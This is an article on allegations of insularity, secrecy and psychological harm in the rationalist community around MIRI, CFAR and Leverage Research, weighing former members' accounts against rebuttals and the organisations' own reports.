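# Insularity and alleged manipulation in the early rationalist community around MIRI and CFAR

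## The organisations, the community and what is alleged

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) are small non-profits in Berkeley, California. MIRI does research intended to make advanced artificial intelligence safe, and CFAR teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. From about 2009, a community whose members call themselves rationalists grew up around both organisations and the online forum LessWrong. Former members have since published accounts of secrecy, pressure to defer to leaders, intrusive psychological work and mental breakdowns. Others who were there dispute much of this.

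The accounts mostly concern six cases: Leverage Research, a research group in the same social circle; conditions at MIRI, as its former researcher Jessica Taylor described them; psychological practices among CFAR's staff; several psychotic episodes around 2017; the handling of complaints against Brent Dill, a community member; and the Zizians, a splinter group whose members now face criminal charges.

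### Two non-profits and a forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a mostly self-taught AI researcher, co-founded MIRI, the older of the two organisations, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that reviewed MIRI in 2016, reported that for years MIRI mainly wrote about AI risk, courted influential thinkers and co-hosted a conference. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematical research. Michael Vassar was its president from 2009 to 2012, Luke Muehlhauser ran it until 2015, and Nate Soares followed. It was never big, and spent $1.65 million in 2015. Soares told Open Philanthropy that $3–4 million a year would cover nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and other staff.

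Yudkowsky opened LessWrong in February 2009. Its founding text was the Sequences, his long series of essays on how to reason.

CFAR came out of MIRI. According to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and Anna Salamon, who had been at MIRI since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to work on the problem. The new group incorporated that year as the Feynman Foundation and took the name CFAR in 2012. Julia Galef was president until the end of 2016, when Salamon took over. Pete Michaud and then Timothy Telleen-Lawton served as executive director after her. By July 2017 CFAR counted 909 workshop alumni.

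Isegoria's *The Happiness Code* (2016) excerpts an article by Jennifer Kahn, who attended a CFAR workshop for the *New York Times Magazine*. Kahn reports that MIRI provided CFAR's original funding and that the two shared an office. Participants paid $3,900 and typically stayed on site for four days and nights. When she attended, 48 people, including twelve staff and volunteers, filled a single house, with extra mattresses on the floor. The only chatter she heard was about rationality and, as far as she could tell, nobody ever left the building. One participant didn't mind the crowding because he already lived with 20 housemates. Another had just moved into a house where everyone was a practising rationalist. Such houses were common enough by 2017 that CFAR apparently ran a competition between them.

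Recruitment increasingly tied the organisations together. CFAR ran a summer programme in 2015 that found staff for MIRI, and in 2018 the two began running workshops for programmers together. In its *Progress Report & Future Plans*, CFAR (2019) said that about half of its workshop output over the previous two years had gone to recruiting and training people for technical AI safety research. It also counted 66 technical researchers at MIRI and four other groups working on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human ones. More than half of them, 38, had attended a workshop that CFAR helped to run. That is a high share, though CFAR chose the five groups itself and was raising money at the time.

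The organisations' funding also passed through a small group of people. Mint reports that the investor Peter Thiel funded MIRI early on. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and its *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* records a grant to CFAR of $1,035,000 over two years. Its *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* describes a further $1 million. Nick Beckstead, a programme officer, was lead investigator on all three grants. When CFAR ran short of money in 2019, it received $150,000 from another fund. The main investigator for that grant was Oliver Habryka, who also ran LessWrong.

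Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers from eight academics and compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might manage in one to three years. It also judged CFAR's management to be below its usual standard. A later, favourable review of MIRI's research changed its view somewhat, and it then aimed to supply about half of MIRI's budget. In 2016 it remarked in passing that relatively few people clearly had the background to assess MIRI's work, because the work fell outside normal academic fields. Anyone at MIRI who wanted an outside opinion of the work's quality therefore had few people to ask.

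### The beliefs that raised the stakes

People in this circle worked from roughly the following argument. An AI far more capable than humans would pursue whatever goals it ended up with. Nobody knows how to make those goals match human goals, and a mismatch could mean human extinction. Hardly anyone is working on the problem. So one more capable person could matter enormously, and so could any training that helps people notice the problem and think clearly about it.

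The claim about numbers was correct for most of the period. Open Philanthropy believed that very few others were paying the alignment problem much attention when MIRI began writing about it in 2001, and as late as 2019 CFAR counted 66 researchers, though it left out people elsewhere. The claim about training has weaker support. Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, reads the Sequences as implicitly promising an art of thinking that can solve readers' problems and admit them to a small elite shaping humanity's future. Brennan, who belongs to the community, says the promise is false. CFAR conceded in 2019 that it had limited ability to track the effects of its workshops.

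Believing the stakes are this large changes which sacrifices seem reasonable. Mike Blume, who lived in an early rationalist group house called Benton House, told Brennan about dragging himself out of bed on the thought that the "lightcone", meaning everything humanity could ever reach, depended on him learning to program. He remembers it as a good time, though not one anybody could keep up forever. He learned real skills and his life improved. The belief doesn't by itself predict harm, but it does make it harder to say that a demand is too much. CFAR reported that five of the 13 long-term employees who had left by 2019 cited burnout as a substantial reason.

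### What exactly is alleged

Complaints about the community tend to arrive in a bundle, and the things in the bundle need quite different evidence.

Insularity is the easiest to check, because most of it can be counted. It is the degree to which members' work, housing, friendships and sources of judgement all lie inside one group. The shared office, the group houses and the overlapping funders establish a good deal of it. None of this is misconduct, but it makes a quarrel more damaging, because one falling-out can affect a person's job, housing and friendships at once. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of troubled groups, told Brennan that people often come out of the same group with very different experiences, and that a major difference is whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

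Secrecy can usually be documented from policies and agreements, so the dispute is about whether it was justified and how it affected those who had to keep quiet. Some of the people involved thought certain AI research was dangerous to publish.

Deference to leaders is much harder to establish. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky may have followed his argument or may have stopped checking it, and an outsider can't tell which. Yudkowsky himself admitted in *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?* (2009) that he couldn't tell whether his long-time readers agreed with him because he made sense. Brennan describes him as surrounding himself with people who disagree with him. The useful evidence is what happened to people who dissented.

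Another issue is psychological work between people of unequal power. It typically took the form of debugging, a guided conversation meant to find and fix a psychological obstacle in one of the participants. This is unremarkable between friends, but a manager who asks an employee about private fears may also decide that employee's pay. The main questions are who did this with whom, whether anyone could comfortably refuse, and where the information went afterwards. For most of these, there is only testimony.

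An allegation of retaliation requires that somebody criticised, that somebody with power then penalised them, and that there is reason to think the criticism caused the penalty, since a ban or a dismissal can have other grounds. An allegation of deliberate manipulation needs more evidence, because it is a claim about intent. Serious harm and a victim's sincerity don't prove intent. Private messages would help, as would proof that someone carried on after learning what the conduct was doing to people. Brennan's interviewees from Leverage Research reported real damage there and also said that no single wrongdoer was behind it. A reader who treats harm and intent to control as one claim will misjudge that case, either by dismissing the harm or by assuming the intent.

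### "Cult" and its neighbours

Some people call the community a "cult". Sociologists of religion once used the word neutrally for a small, novel group outside the established traditions, but in popular speech it came to mean a dangerous group under a manipulative leader. The sociologist James Richardson traced this change in a 1993 paper and argued that scholars should largely stop using the word. Many now write "new religious movement" instead. Some clinicians kept "cult" for groups that combine a worshipped leader, systematic pressure on members' thinking, and exploitation. The objection to the word is that using it prejudges the evidence and conflates strange beliefs with cruel treatment.

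"High-demand group" is a milder term than "cult". It refers to a group that asks for unusual commitment of time, belief and loyalty, whether or not those demands do harm. Monasteries and Olympic squads both qualify. Neither term is precise. *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult*, an anonymous post about the neighbouring effective altruism movement, found no established academic definition or checklist for "cult" or "highly demanding group".

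The term "coercive control" comes from research on domestic abuse. The sociologist Evan Stark, in a 2007 book of that name, used it for a pattern of isolation, intimidation and regulation of everyday life that takes away a person's freedom, often with little physical violence. Writers on cults have since adopted the term. According to Brennan, many academics who study abusive groups attribute the control to things like threats, sleep deprivation and isolation, and treat the group's beliefs as rationalisation. Most of Brennan's ten interviewees insisted that in their groups the beliefs caused the harm. The interviewees included Brennan's exes and former clients, which probably made them franker, but they are certainly not a neutral sample.

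The best-known checklist is the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's. He drew it up in 1961 after interviewing 40 people who had been through "thought reform" in Communist China. It has eight items:

- Milieu control: the group governs what members hear and whom they talk to.
- Mystical manipulation: leaders engineer experiences that seem spontaneous and credit them to a higher purpose.
- Demand for purity: the world divides into pure and impure, and members must strive for perfection.
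- Confession: members disclose their faults to the group.
- Sacred science: the doctrine is beyond question and claims scientific exactness.
- Loaded language: stock phrases cut thinking short.
- Doctrine over person: where experience contradicts the doctrine, experience gives way.
- Dispensing of existence: the group decides whose life counts.

Counting how many of Lifton's eight criteria a group meets reveals very little, because many ordinary institutions meet some of them. Army basic training controls the milieu, demands a kind of purity and has its own language. Medical residency takes over a person's waking hours, and psychoanalytic institutes require something close to confession. A CFAR workshop, with everyone in one house talking about one subject in its own jargon, would meet a couple of the criteria, as would a silent meditation retreat. Lifton himself wrote that many fairly moderate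 environments show some of the signs. The list works as eight separate questions, each with an answer that can be more or less bad.

### Yudkowsky's warnings of 2007

Yudkowsky had made much the same point in two essays published in December 2007, before LessWrong existed. Both became part of the Sequences.

*Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* argues that a group needs no hidden flaw to become cultish. Favouring insiders and glorifying the shared goal are normal human behaviour, so any group with an unusual aim drifts towards cultishness unless it constantly works against the drift. According to the essay, a good cause gives no protection, and neither does calling the cause "rationality", as happened in the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand. The essay recommends asking "How much cultishness and where?" instead of whether a group is a cult. Its model is science, where one can identify particular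 defences, such as blinded peer review, and ask how well they work. A reader objected in a comment below the essay that even if ordinary human nature can produce a cultish group, one individual's peculiarities may still explain what happened in a given instance. This objection matters for several of the cases.

*Cultish Countercultishness* discusses the nervous question "This isn't a cult, is it?" Yudkowsky observes that items on the standard lists of cult characteristics also describe political parties and corporations, and that each side in an online argument picks the item that suits it. He suspects that the nervousness is mostly fear of looking odd, the same fear that keeps people inside real cults. He advises examining a group's characteristics one at a time and judging its reasoning for oneself. He considers sleep deprivation or threats against dissenters reason enough not to join a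 group, whatever it is called. He also considers his own project at risk, writing, "Giving people advice about how to think is an inherently dangerous business."

The community's founder did see the danger, but his remedy is less developed than his diagnosis. The second essay makes each person responsible for not thinking cultishly, and neither essay proposes a complaints procedure, a rule about managers probing employees' psychology, or an outside body with the power to intervene. In late 2019 CFAR was still only planning an outside advisory board, which would have no formal decision-making power. Vigilance is also hardest for members whose job, home and friends all depend on the group. Sleep deprivation and threats are a high threshold, and much of what former members later described falls below it.

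### Main events

- 2000: Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, later MIRI.
- December 2007: Yudkowsky publishes the two essays on cults.
- February 2009: LessWrong opens.
- 2011: Leverage Research begins work.
- 2012: CFAR takes its name and starts regular workshops.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI and turns to technical research.
- Around 2017: Several people in or near the community have psychotic episodes; the cause remains in dispute.
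- September 2018: CFAR disbands its alumni disputes council over its handling of allegations against Brent Dill.
- 2019: Leverage Research breaks up in its original form.
- November 2019: Police arrest Ziz LaSota and three others at a masked protest against a CFAR alumni reunion.
- 2020: CFAR's offices close in the pandemic and it suspends workshops, as CFAR's *December Newsletter* recounts.
- October 2021: Zoe Curzi publishes an account of Leverage Research, and Jessica Taylor one of MIRI and CFAR.
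- November 2022: A California landlord, Curtis Lind, survives an attack that police attribute to three Zizians, and shoots one of them dead.
- January 2025: Lind dies in a stabbing; a US border agent and a Zizian die in a shootout in Vermont.
- February 2025: Maryland police arrest LaSota and two others on trespassing and gun charges; LaSota denies wrongdoing.
- February 2026: Seven people tied to the group are in jail awaiting trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026).
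- November 2026: LaSota is to represent herself in a federal gun case, reports Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

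## Leverage Research, 2011–2019

Leverage Research was a non-profit in Oakland, California, whose members studied human psychology, largely by experimenting on themselves and each other. It was independent of MIRI and CFAR, but it recruited from the same circles and shared a major donor with MIRI. It is the best documented of the groups around them, and later accounts compare other groups with it. Jessica Taylor, for instance, wrote her October 2021 account of MIRI and CFAR partly as a comparison with Leverage.

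The journalist Lydia Laurenson published the fullest history, *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, in mid-2026. She interviewed the founder and many former members, and professional fact-checkers checked the article. She is also a close friend of one of her main sources, gave a toast at his wedding to another main source, and has discussed her own spiritual experiences with former members. So she knows the group's inner life well, and she is probably gentler about its stranger claims than most reporters would be.

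### Founding, money and neighbours

Geoff Anders, a philosopher with a doctorate from Rutgers, founded Leverage in 2011. He had a flowchart of his life plan that started with "Answer all philosophical questions" and ended with "Improve the world as much as possible". In 2012 he told Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire, that the main obstacle to solving the world's problems was a lack of insight into human behaviour. According to Laurenson, Tallinn gave him $100,000 and Peter Thiel then gave hundreds of thousands more.

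Leverage began as part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. In 2013 it hosted the movement's first community conference in its house. Its fifth employee, Nevin Freeman, came through LessWrong and a visiting fellowship at MIRI. Anders attended a CFAR workshop in 2012 and taught a class at the next one.

The organisation soon moved into a four-storey apartment building on Lake Merritt. BayAreaHuman, an anonymous LessWrong user, estimated in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021) that perhaps half the members lived there. Researchers could study more or less what they liked, and one compared the freedom to tenure. They sang sea shanties, put on plays and went to Denny's at two in the morning. But Leverage's leaders controlled the housing, and Laurenson reports that some foreign members' visas depended on their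 jobs. Many members dated colleagues and did something close to therapy with them, so a person's employer, landlord, partner and therapist could all come from the same few dozen people.

Leverage's relations with neighbouring groups deteriorated. Anders discussed this publicly with Anna Salamon of CFAR on October 23, 2021, ten days after a former member's account of Leverage had caused an uproar. According to a summary in the LessWrong discussion of that account, *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), early warmth gave way to philosophical differences and a belief, possibly unfair, that Leverage was poaching donors. Leverage's members came to feel shunned. Some of the distrust came from the Pareto Fellowship, a programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a British charity, for which about 20 mostly undergraduate-aged people stayed in Leverage's building in the summer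 of 2016. One fellow wrote under the *Common knowledge* post that some of them only learned on arrival that Leverage was involved, and that nobody had given informed consent to what felt like psychological experiments. CEA apologised for its lack of oversight. Another fellow, Jordan Alexander, who was 18 at the time, remembers making lasting friendships that summer and growing more personally than professionally.

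### Connection Theory, charting and belief reporting

Anders drafted a theory of psychology, Connection Theory, during his doctorate. According to the theory, people have certain basic goals, and everything they do serves those goals, given what they believe. A self-defeating habit must therefore rest on some belief that makes the habit look useful, and finding and changing that belief should change the habit.

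In charting, two people used a whiteboard or notebook to draw boxes for the subject's actions and beliefs, with arrows between them, until they reached a belief that seemed to support the rest. Freeman used the method on his discomfort at walking past strangers. He and a colleague traced the feeling to beliefs about how society labels some people creepy, and they discussed those beliefs until he felt them change. He told Laurenson that he then felt waves of tingling and calm, and that he was noticeably less anxious in public afterwards.

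A LessWrong commenter describes a related technique, belief reporting, which they learned from someone who had attended a Leverage workshop. The subject resolves to tell the truth and then says a sentence such as "I'm a capable person". If the subject doesn't believe it, some physical resistance is supposed to appear. The subject then tries out explanations of the form "I'm not a capable person because X", keeps the ones that meet no resistance, and repeats the process on each X. This often leads to an underlying confusion that the subject would reject on reflection. Once that is cleared up, the subject and the person guiding them work back towards the original sentence.

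Leverage's own *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024) describes eliciting verbal reports and building models from them as the programme's central activity. A report about one's own mind is easily influenced by the person asking. Anders had a partial answer. Laurenson recounts a walk on which Anders asked Tyler Alterman, who had left academic psychology over its failures of replication, to imagine a pill that made him float for five minutes. Anders then asked whether, if the pill worked twice, Alterman would need a randomised trial to believe it. Alterman and others concluded that they should look for effects too large to need such a trial.

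The argument works for levitation, since people don't float by themselves, but much less well for anxiety, mood and headaches, which come and go and often respond to expectation or to an hour of a friend's attention. One researcher who charted her beliefs about her recurring headaches in 2016 reported eight years later that the headaches were much better. That may well be true, but it would take a control group to find out whether the charting was the cause.

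By 2016, Leverage's recruiters read candidates a warning that its psychological techniques could cause shaking, severe depression, paranoia, nightmares and sexual arousal. Few of the people using the techniques had professional training in psychology. One researcher's sessions brought up what seemed to be memories of childhood abuse. He knew that recovered memories are unreliable, which added to his confusion.

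### Bodywork and the "demons"

The talk of demons grew out of bodywork, a loose name for practices that use light touch or gesture to change someone's mental state. In 2015 a funder introduced several members to a teacher of energy healing, and some took her two-year course, which cost about $10,000 per person. In 2017 the same funder sent a second teacher, whom Laurenson calls David. Former members recall him saying that he could cause or heal cancer with a touch. He did not answer Laurenson's requests for comment, and someone who knows him told her his time at Leverage had traumatised him.

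By then the researchers thought they had found areas of the mind that attention couldn't easily enter. Emily Crotteau, a biology graduate, helped develop a way to reach them, in which she touched and "read" a person's body while a colleague charted the person. Images started to come up in sessions. Anders once pictured a warehouse with conveyor belts, and two colleagues exclaimed that they had seen it too. Members called these images "intention objects", a deliberately neutral term for something that appeared in the mind's eye and sometimes seemed to have a will of its own.

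Some groups then replaced the neutral term with "demon" and "entity", and went from describing an image to worrying about catching one. James Dama, a chemical physicist by training, modelled the objects as viruses that reproduce in a host, who could become immune by working on whatever emotional weakness the object exploited. Some members took this as a metaphor for how distress spreads in a close group. Others took it literally and acted on it. Tee Barnett told Laurenson that people in his group said he was passing objects to them "like a germ" and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left.

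Freeman proposed a simple test of a related claim, that practitioners could sense information about a person from several feet away: they would try to tell whether anyone was behind a wall. His colleagues brought him examples instead, and he could always think of an ordinary way they might have got the information. The warehouse example has the same weakness, because people who spend years in one building comparing their mental images will sometimes share one, and nobody seems to have written the images down separately before comparing them.

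Members call the last months of 2018 the "Intention War", when rival factions suspected each other of psychic attack. There had already been at least one clear warning. On July 4, Crotteau called a meeting about the safety of bodywork, where she listed headaches, fevers, nausea and fear, and colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. She recommended slowing down. She says Anders later rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment, while Anders says he believed she and her friends were trying to monopolise the technique. He was also under pressure to produce results, having promised Thiel in 2017 that within three years Leverage would find or create ten "masters", people of outstanding ability in some discipline.

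The fear also spread to people who had never worked at Leverage. One commenter in the *Zoe Curzi’s Experience* discussion described a friend who was dating a former member. The friend said that the commenter "contained an object" and demanded secrecy about it. The two ended up living in the same house under rules against talking or sharing a room, and both moved out a month later.

On June 30, 2019, Anders called everyone together, announced that the project no longer fulfilled its function, and took the staff photographs down from the wall. Most employees left. The small organisation that kept the name turned to the history of science. Its LessWrong profile, *About Leverage Research*, lists changes that suggest what the old organisation had lacked: clear reporting lines, set working hours, defined roles, and a separation between work and personal life.

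### The first public list, September 2021

BayAreaHuman had befriended several members between 2016 and 2018 and had not personally been harmed. The post was meant to give people now dealing with Anders some basic facts about his earlier project. At least three former members reviewed it before publication. A former employee, also anonymous, then answered it point by point, and a second former employee agreed with the answer. Larissa Rowe replied for Leverage.

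| Subject | BayAreaHuman | Former employee | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Members signed an agreement not to publish almost anything; one got a stern reprimand for starting an unrelated blog | The policy was milder than at ordinary companies and allowed personal blogs | Until 2016 long pieces online needed permission; after that, unrelated ones did not |
| Training | Paid members had to do debugging with a trainer who also judged their work | Training was optional, members chose their trainer, and trainers were not managers | Nobody ever had to do it |
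| Aim | To take over US or world government | False; the aim was to improve the world through social science | No direct reply |
| Uniqueness | Only Leverage had a plan that could save the world | Neither believed this nor felt pressure to | No direct reply |
| Relationships | Anders had relationships with three subordinates | Misleading: one began before the woman was hired, and the hiring committee knew | Three long-term consensual relationships; no policy on dating |

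Several of these contradictions are smaller than they first appear. One description of the secrecy rules fits the policy before its 2016 revision, and the other fits the policy after it. On training, BayAreaHuman replied that individual trainers set a strong expectation whatever the written policy was. A trainee might reasonably fear losing money or standing by refusing, and the organisation had an interest in what the trainee came to believe. The former employee also made an exception for two smaller groups whose members routinely trained one another. The policy forbade trainers to pass on what they learned about a client, which would have protected clients if trainers followed it.

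There is little evidence that Leverage plotted to seize a government, though its ambition was evidently enormous, and the claim is partly a matter of wording. Alexander, who read Leverage's plan in 2016, says it was to train capable people with good values who would then take up positions of power, with no central direction. Someone who visited for a couple of months in 2014 described members who intended to become people like Elon Musk and take over the world. Olli Payne, who spent time with members from 2018, understood "world-saving" as a deliberately campy phrase for improving things.

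The post's title caused a separate argument. The former employee thought false claims were especially harmful in a post billed as common knowledge. Another commenter objected that a widely shared rumour is still not knowledge. BayAreaHuman removed "facts" from the title after someone else complained that it made any differing account look like a challenge to what everyone knew. A commenter with three to six contacts connected to Leverage later wrote in the *Zoe Curzi's Experience* discussion that each concrete point in the post seemed true or reasonable to the commenter or to at least one contact. The points are also weaker evidence than they appear. One reader said they had written an equally damning-sounding list about the organisation behind LessWrong. Another remarked that many rationalist organisations are secretive and believe they are saving the world, but added after Curzi's essay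 appeared that its contents were very concerning and unlike anything they had met in other such groups.

Leverage invited some of the favourable comments. The commenter who checked the post claimed that somebody, "probably Geoff", had emailed friends of the organisation, calling the post an unwarranted attack and encouraging them to flood the discussion with good experiences. Alexander said a friend at Leverage had asked whether he would share his. Joe Corabi, a philosophy professor and old friend of Anders, said he had discussed writing something with Anders first. This does not make the comments dishonest, and the commenter who complained about the email thought many were sincere, but readers cannot estimate from them what share of members were happy.

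Leverage's defenders had their own reasons to keep quiet. The former employee had received hate mail for working there, and complained that rationalists tended to dismiss any good report as brainwashing. That is a serious objection, because someone who takes praise as evidence of brainwashing can no longer learn that the gossip was wrong.

### Zoe Curzi's account

Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published *My Experience with Leverage Research* on October 13, 2021. The essay is more than 8,000 words long and was the first detailed public account by a member under her own name. Until then, the main critical claims had come from people who could not say how they knew.

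Curzi described the power trainers had over the people they trained and a world-saving plan that depended on Leverage. She coined the term "rarity narrative" for members' underlying belief that only their group could do something of supreme importance. BayAreaHuman had reported the same belief a month earlier. It makes leaving harder, because a person who holds it gives up the cause along with the job. The 2014 visitor supported this part of the account in the *Zoe Curzi's Experience* discussion, recalling people who claimed that Connection Theory had "solved psychology" and who worked about 80 hours a week. He also found inequalities of power, but encountered no non-disclosure agreement or talk of demons.

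By her account, Curzi's worst experiences came in the later period. In passages that Laurenson quotes, she wrote of "many months of near constant terror at being mentally invaded". On most nights she prayed for hours to get rid of demons she felt she had picked up from colleagues. She called this insane but said she had experienced real effects. After leaving, she recognised herself in a list of the after-effects of cults and reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

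She also wrote about an agreement that people signed as the group broke up. Others in the community have described it as something like a non-disclosure agreement that relied on social pressure. Such pressure can silence people without the threat of a lawsuit, since former colleagues remained each other's friends, business partners and references. After the visitor of 2014 commented openly in 2021, someone emailed him that Anders had speculated that he had written an anonymous critical post from 2018. He had written it, and he resented that the speculation weakened his anonymity.

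Anders called the essay basically honest and said it had taken courage to write. In a public letter, he then offered to repay former employees what they had spent on therapy and named intermediaries, including Salamon, for anyone who didn't trust Leverage.

The former colleagues who spoke to Laurenson supported Curzi, and some were grateful to her, but many thought she had described other people inaccurately. They admitted using the word "séance", for example, but said she misrepresented the activity. One member of her own working group said many of her specifics were the opposite of what happened. Curzi had also written that she believed at least one person had a "full-on psychic break". Laurenson found the person she probably meant, who denies it and says odd ways of talking were normal there. The person's boss recalled them doing their job as usual. Barnett's account does support Curzi's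 central claim. He spent time in the same working group and independently describes its talk of demons, fear of contagion and cleansing meditations. Curzi's account of her own experience is therefore much better supported than her account of other people's mental states.

Another former employee, Cathleen, answered with *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*. She argued that psychology is vast and deep, and that people who seriously try to understand it will probably find very strange things along the way. This is a reasonable defence of exploring psychology, but it doesn't settle whether a manager should have been exploring an employee's mind, or whether the work should have continued after the July 2018 meeting.

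In April 2018 an employee Anders was involved with discovered that he had a secret romance with another colleague, with whom he practised bodywork. He told Laurenson that this was "the worst thing I've done" and that he had reasoned much less well during that period, perhaps because of the experiments. Many members believed his romances affected who got resources. One woman also filed a formal complaint of sexual abuse against a different senior man. An internal investigation concluded that the man had shown bad judgement. He denies any wrongdoing and says the complaint came from a former girlfriend, not a co-worker.

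### The inquiry of 2022

Leverage published the results of an internal inquiry into these experiences in April 2022. Laurenson says Anders conducted and published it, though Matt Falshaw, one of the intermediaries named in Anders's letter, seems to have done much of the work. The report attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulty of an intense and unusual project with complicated social relations, and to the challenges of psychological self-improvement. It also discussed mistakes in how the organisation was set up, which at least one critic of Leverage thought it described well.

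Readers took from the inquiry that three to five of roughly 45 people, or about one in ten, had extremely negative experiences. This is close to what others had guessed before the inquiry. An outsider with friends in the group had estimated that dozens of people had a roughly fine time and at least a handful did not, and the former employee who defended Leverage knew of at least two who did not.

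Even so, the figure is uncertain, because some of the people with the worst experiences refused to talk to the investigators, who had to estimate how many there were without their evidence. Crotteau and Dama took part, hoping to hold Leverage to account, and now say that the result "whitewashed" it. Laurenson reports that several others were also bitterly disappointed. The report is best read as Leverage's considered account of itself, with its admissions more credible than its reassurances, because Leverage ran the inquiry and its founder published the findings.

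### Why members' experiences differed so much

Anders deliberately imposed little structure. Teams formed, split and set their own rules, and a member of one could know very little about daily life in another. The sociology researchers and the people building Reserve, a cryptocurrency company meant to raise money for the wider project, had much less to do with bodywork. A former Reserve employee in the *Zoe Curzi's Experience* discussion called Reserve one of the more functional parts of Leverage. People in the psychology groups spent their days looking for hidden things in each other's minds, and most of the serious harm anyone has described happened in those groups.

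Experiences at Leverage varied by period about as much as by team. In a comment on the *Common knowledge* post, a man who had spent time at Leverage called the label "high-demand group" absurd, because people complained of too much freedom and often skipped supposedly mandatory meetings. Another commenter replied that this had changed around 2017, when schedules filled up. The first man agreed that this might be right, saying he had been away working on Reserve by then and was not a reliable witness for the later years.

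Among the other defenders, Alexander was at Leverage for one summer in 2016, Corabi volunteered from a distance and had not visited for several years, and Payne started his job in August 2019, after the break-up. All three could be telling the truth without contradicting Curzi about 2018. The anonymous former employee is a stronger witness for the defence, having been there in the final year, and describes opting out of training and group experiments several times without trouble. Barnett also said no, but he lost his place in his group as a result.

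Members knew the group could become a cult. Crotteau recalls that, to avoid this, they repeatedly watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" and also watched a documentary about a fake guru who acquired real followers. They were watching for a domineering leader with a single doctrine, but Leverage had dozens of people with different beliefs and a founder who avoided making rules. When one group decided that a colleague was contagious, no one had the job of stopping it.

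## MIRI: research secrecy and the belief in a unique mission

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Within days of Curzi's essay on Leverage, she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), which compares each of Curzi's points with her own experience. Curzi's good reception had made Taylor less afraid to speak. The blogger Aella had also commented that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented such things, and that trouble usually came from isolated subgroups under a strong leader. Taylor thought this was definitely false. She argued that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR, at about the same time.

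She had liked a good deal about MIRI. After a master's degree at Stanford, she turned down a machine-learning job at Google for a lower-paid one at MIRI, because she thought the problem mattered more and the people would be interesting. She did some of her best research there, including work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. She met many of her friends through MIRI and LessWrong, and in 2021 she still didn't regret joining. She also disliked the "cult" framing, since ordinary companies can damage their employees too, and she asked readers not to look for scapegoats. Some of Curzi's complaints didn't apply. MIRI never overbooked her calendar or pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, though she says that years earlier, during a legal dispute, it had pressed members to sign one.

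The thesis depends heavily on the word "around", because much of the post concerns CFAR or people who worked for neither organisation. Taylor admitted that responsibility was harder to assign than at Leverage, where it was fairly clear who was inside. Someone who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI objected to treating the two as one. Their experience had been very unlike Taylor's, though they said this did not make hers false. Her claims about MIRI as an employer are narrower and easier to check than the thesis as a whole.

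Nate Soares, MIRI's director and Taylor's former boss, answered in the comments. He kept his reply short because he worried that criticism from a former employer might discourage people from speaking. He wrote that Taylor was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them", but he recognised some of the conversations and felt misunderstood. He also remembered regular miscommunication between them before she left. In December Taylor published *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), a longer account centred on secrecy. Soares replied to it in more detail, and Taylor corrected it in several places. For many of the claims, readers can therefore compare two memories of the same conversation.

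### Secret projects

According to Taylor, MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She says researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project might then have to admit it. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, whom she later named as Soares, and he would connect people with similar projects. A friend she told about the rule called it a standard tactic of abusive cults.

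Soares remembers the origin differently. Some researchers wanted to do closed research, and the staff then argued at length about what a project could keep private: its results, its direction, even the names of the people on it. He recalls trying to get everyone back to work by telling a group of them to come to him if they had trouble. Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the policy at a meeting, from the top down, and complaining about it. She allowed that MIRI might have changed it afterwards and that not everyone remembers it. They agree that there were closed projects, that people discussed hiding who was on them, and that Soares offered himself as a go-between. They disagree about whether he was giving an order, though staff could easily have heard one when he thought he was offering help.

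Some readers thought the rule unremarkable, since people with government security clearances follow stricter ones and may not even admit that certain projects exist. Taylor replied that MIRI's rule only concealed who was working on something secret, and that knowing this would reveal almost nothing about AI. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying more. That seems right, and it makes the rule look like a poor one. She also inferred that the rule probably served some other purpose, such as isolating people to dominate them, though perhaps without anyone intending it. This inference is much weaker, because careful people arguing over hard cases can produce a silly rule without any such purpose, and Soares describes that kind of argument.

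### Timelines

"Timelines" are estimates of how soon AI will match human abilities. At a conference in early 2017, Taylor heard another attendee talk of a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in five to 15 years, and leaders at MIRI and CFAR moved towards that view. Taylor disagreed. She reports that people tried hard to change her mind and warned her that talking openly about AI, even in the abstract, endangered the world. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, somebody discouraged her because a real conversation about it among rationalists would supposedly make AI come sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were.

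The estimate she resisted covers 2022 to 2032, and nothing since has refuted it. She objects to how people argued for it. A community member told her that if she doubted short timelines, she must think herself better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. She later added in a note that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of arguing.

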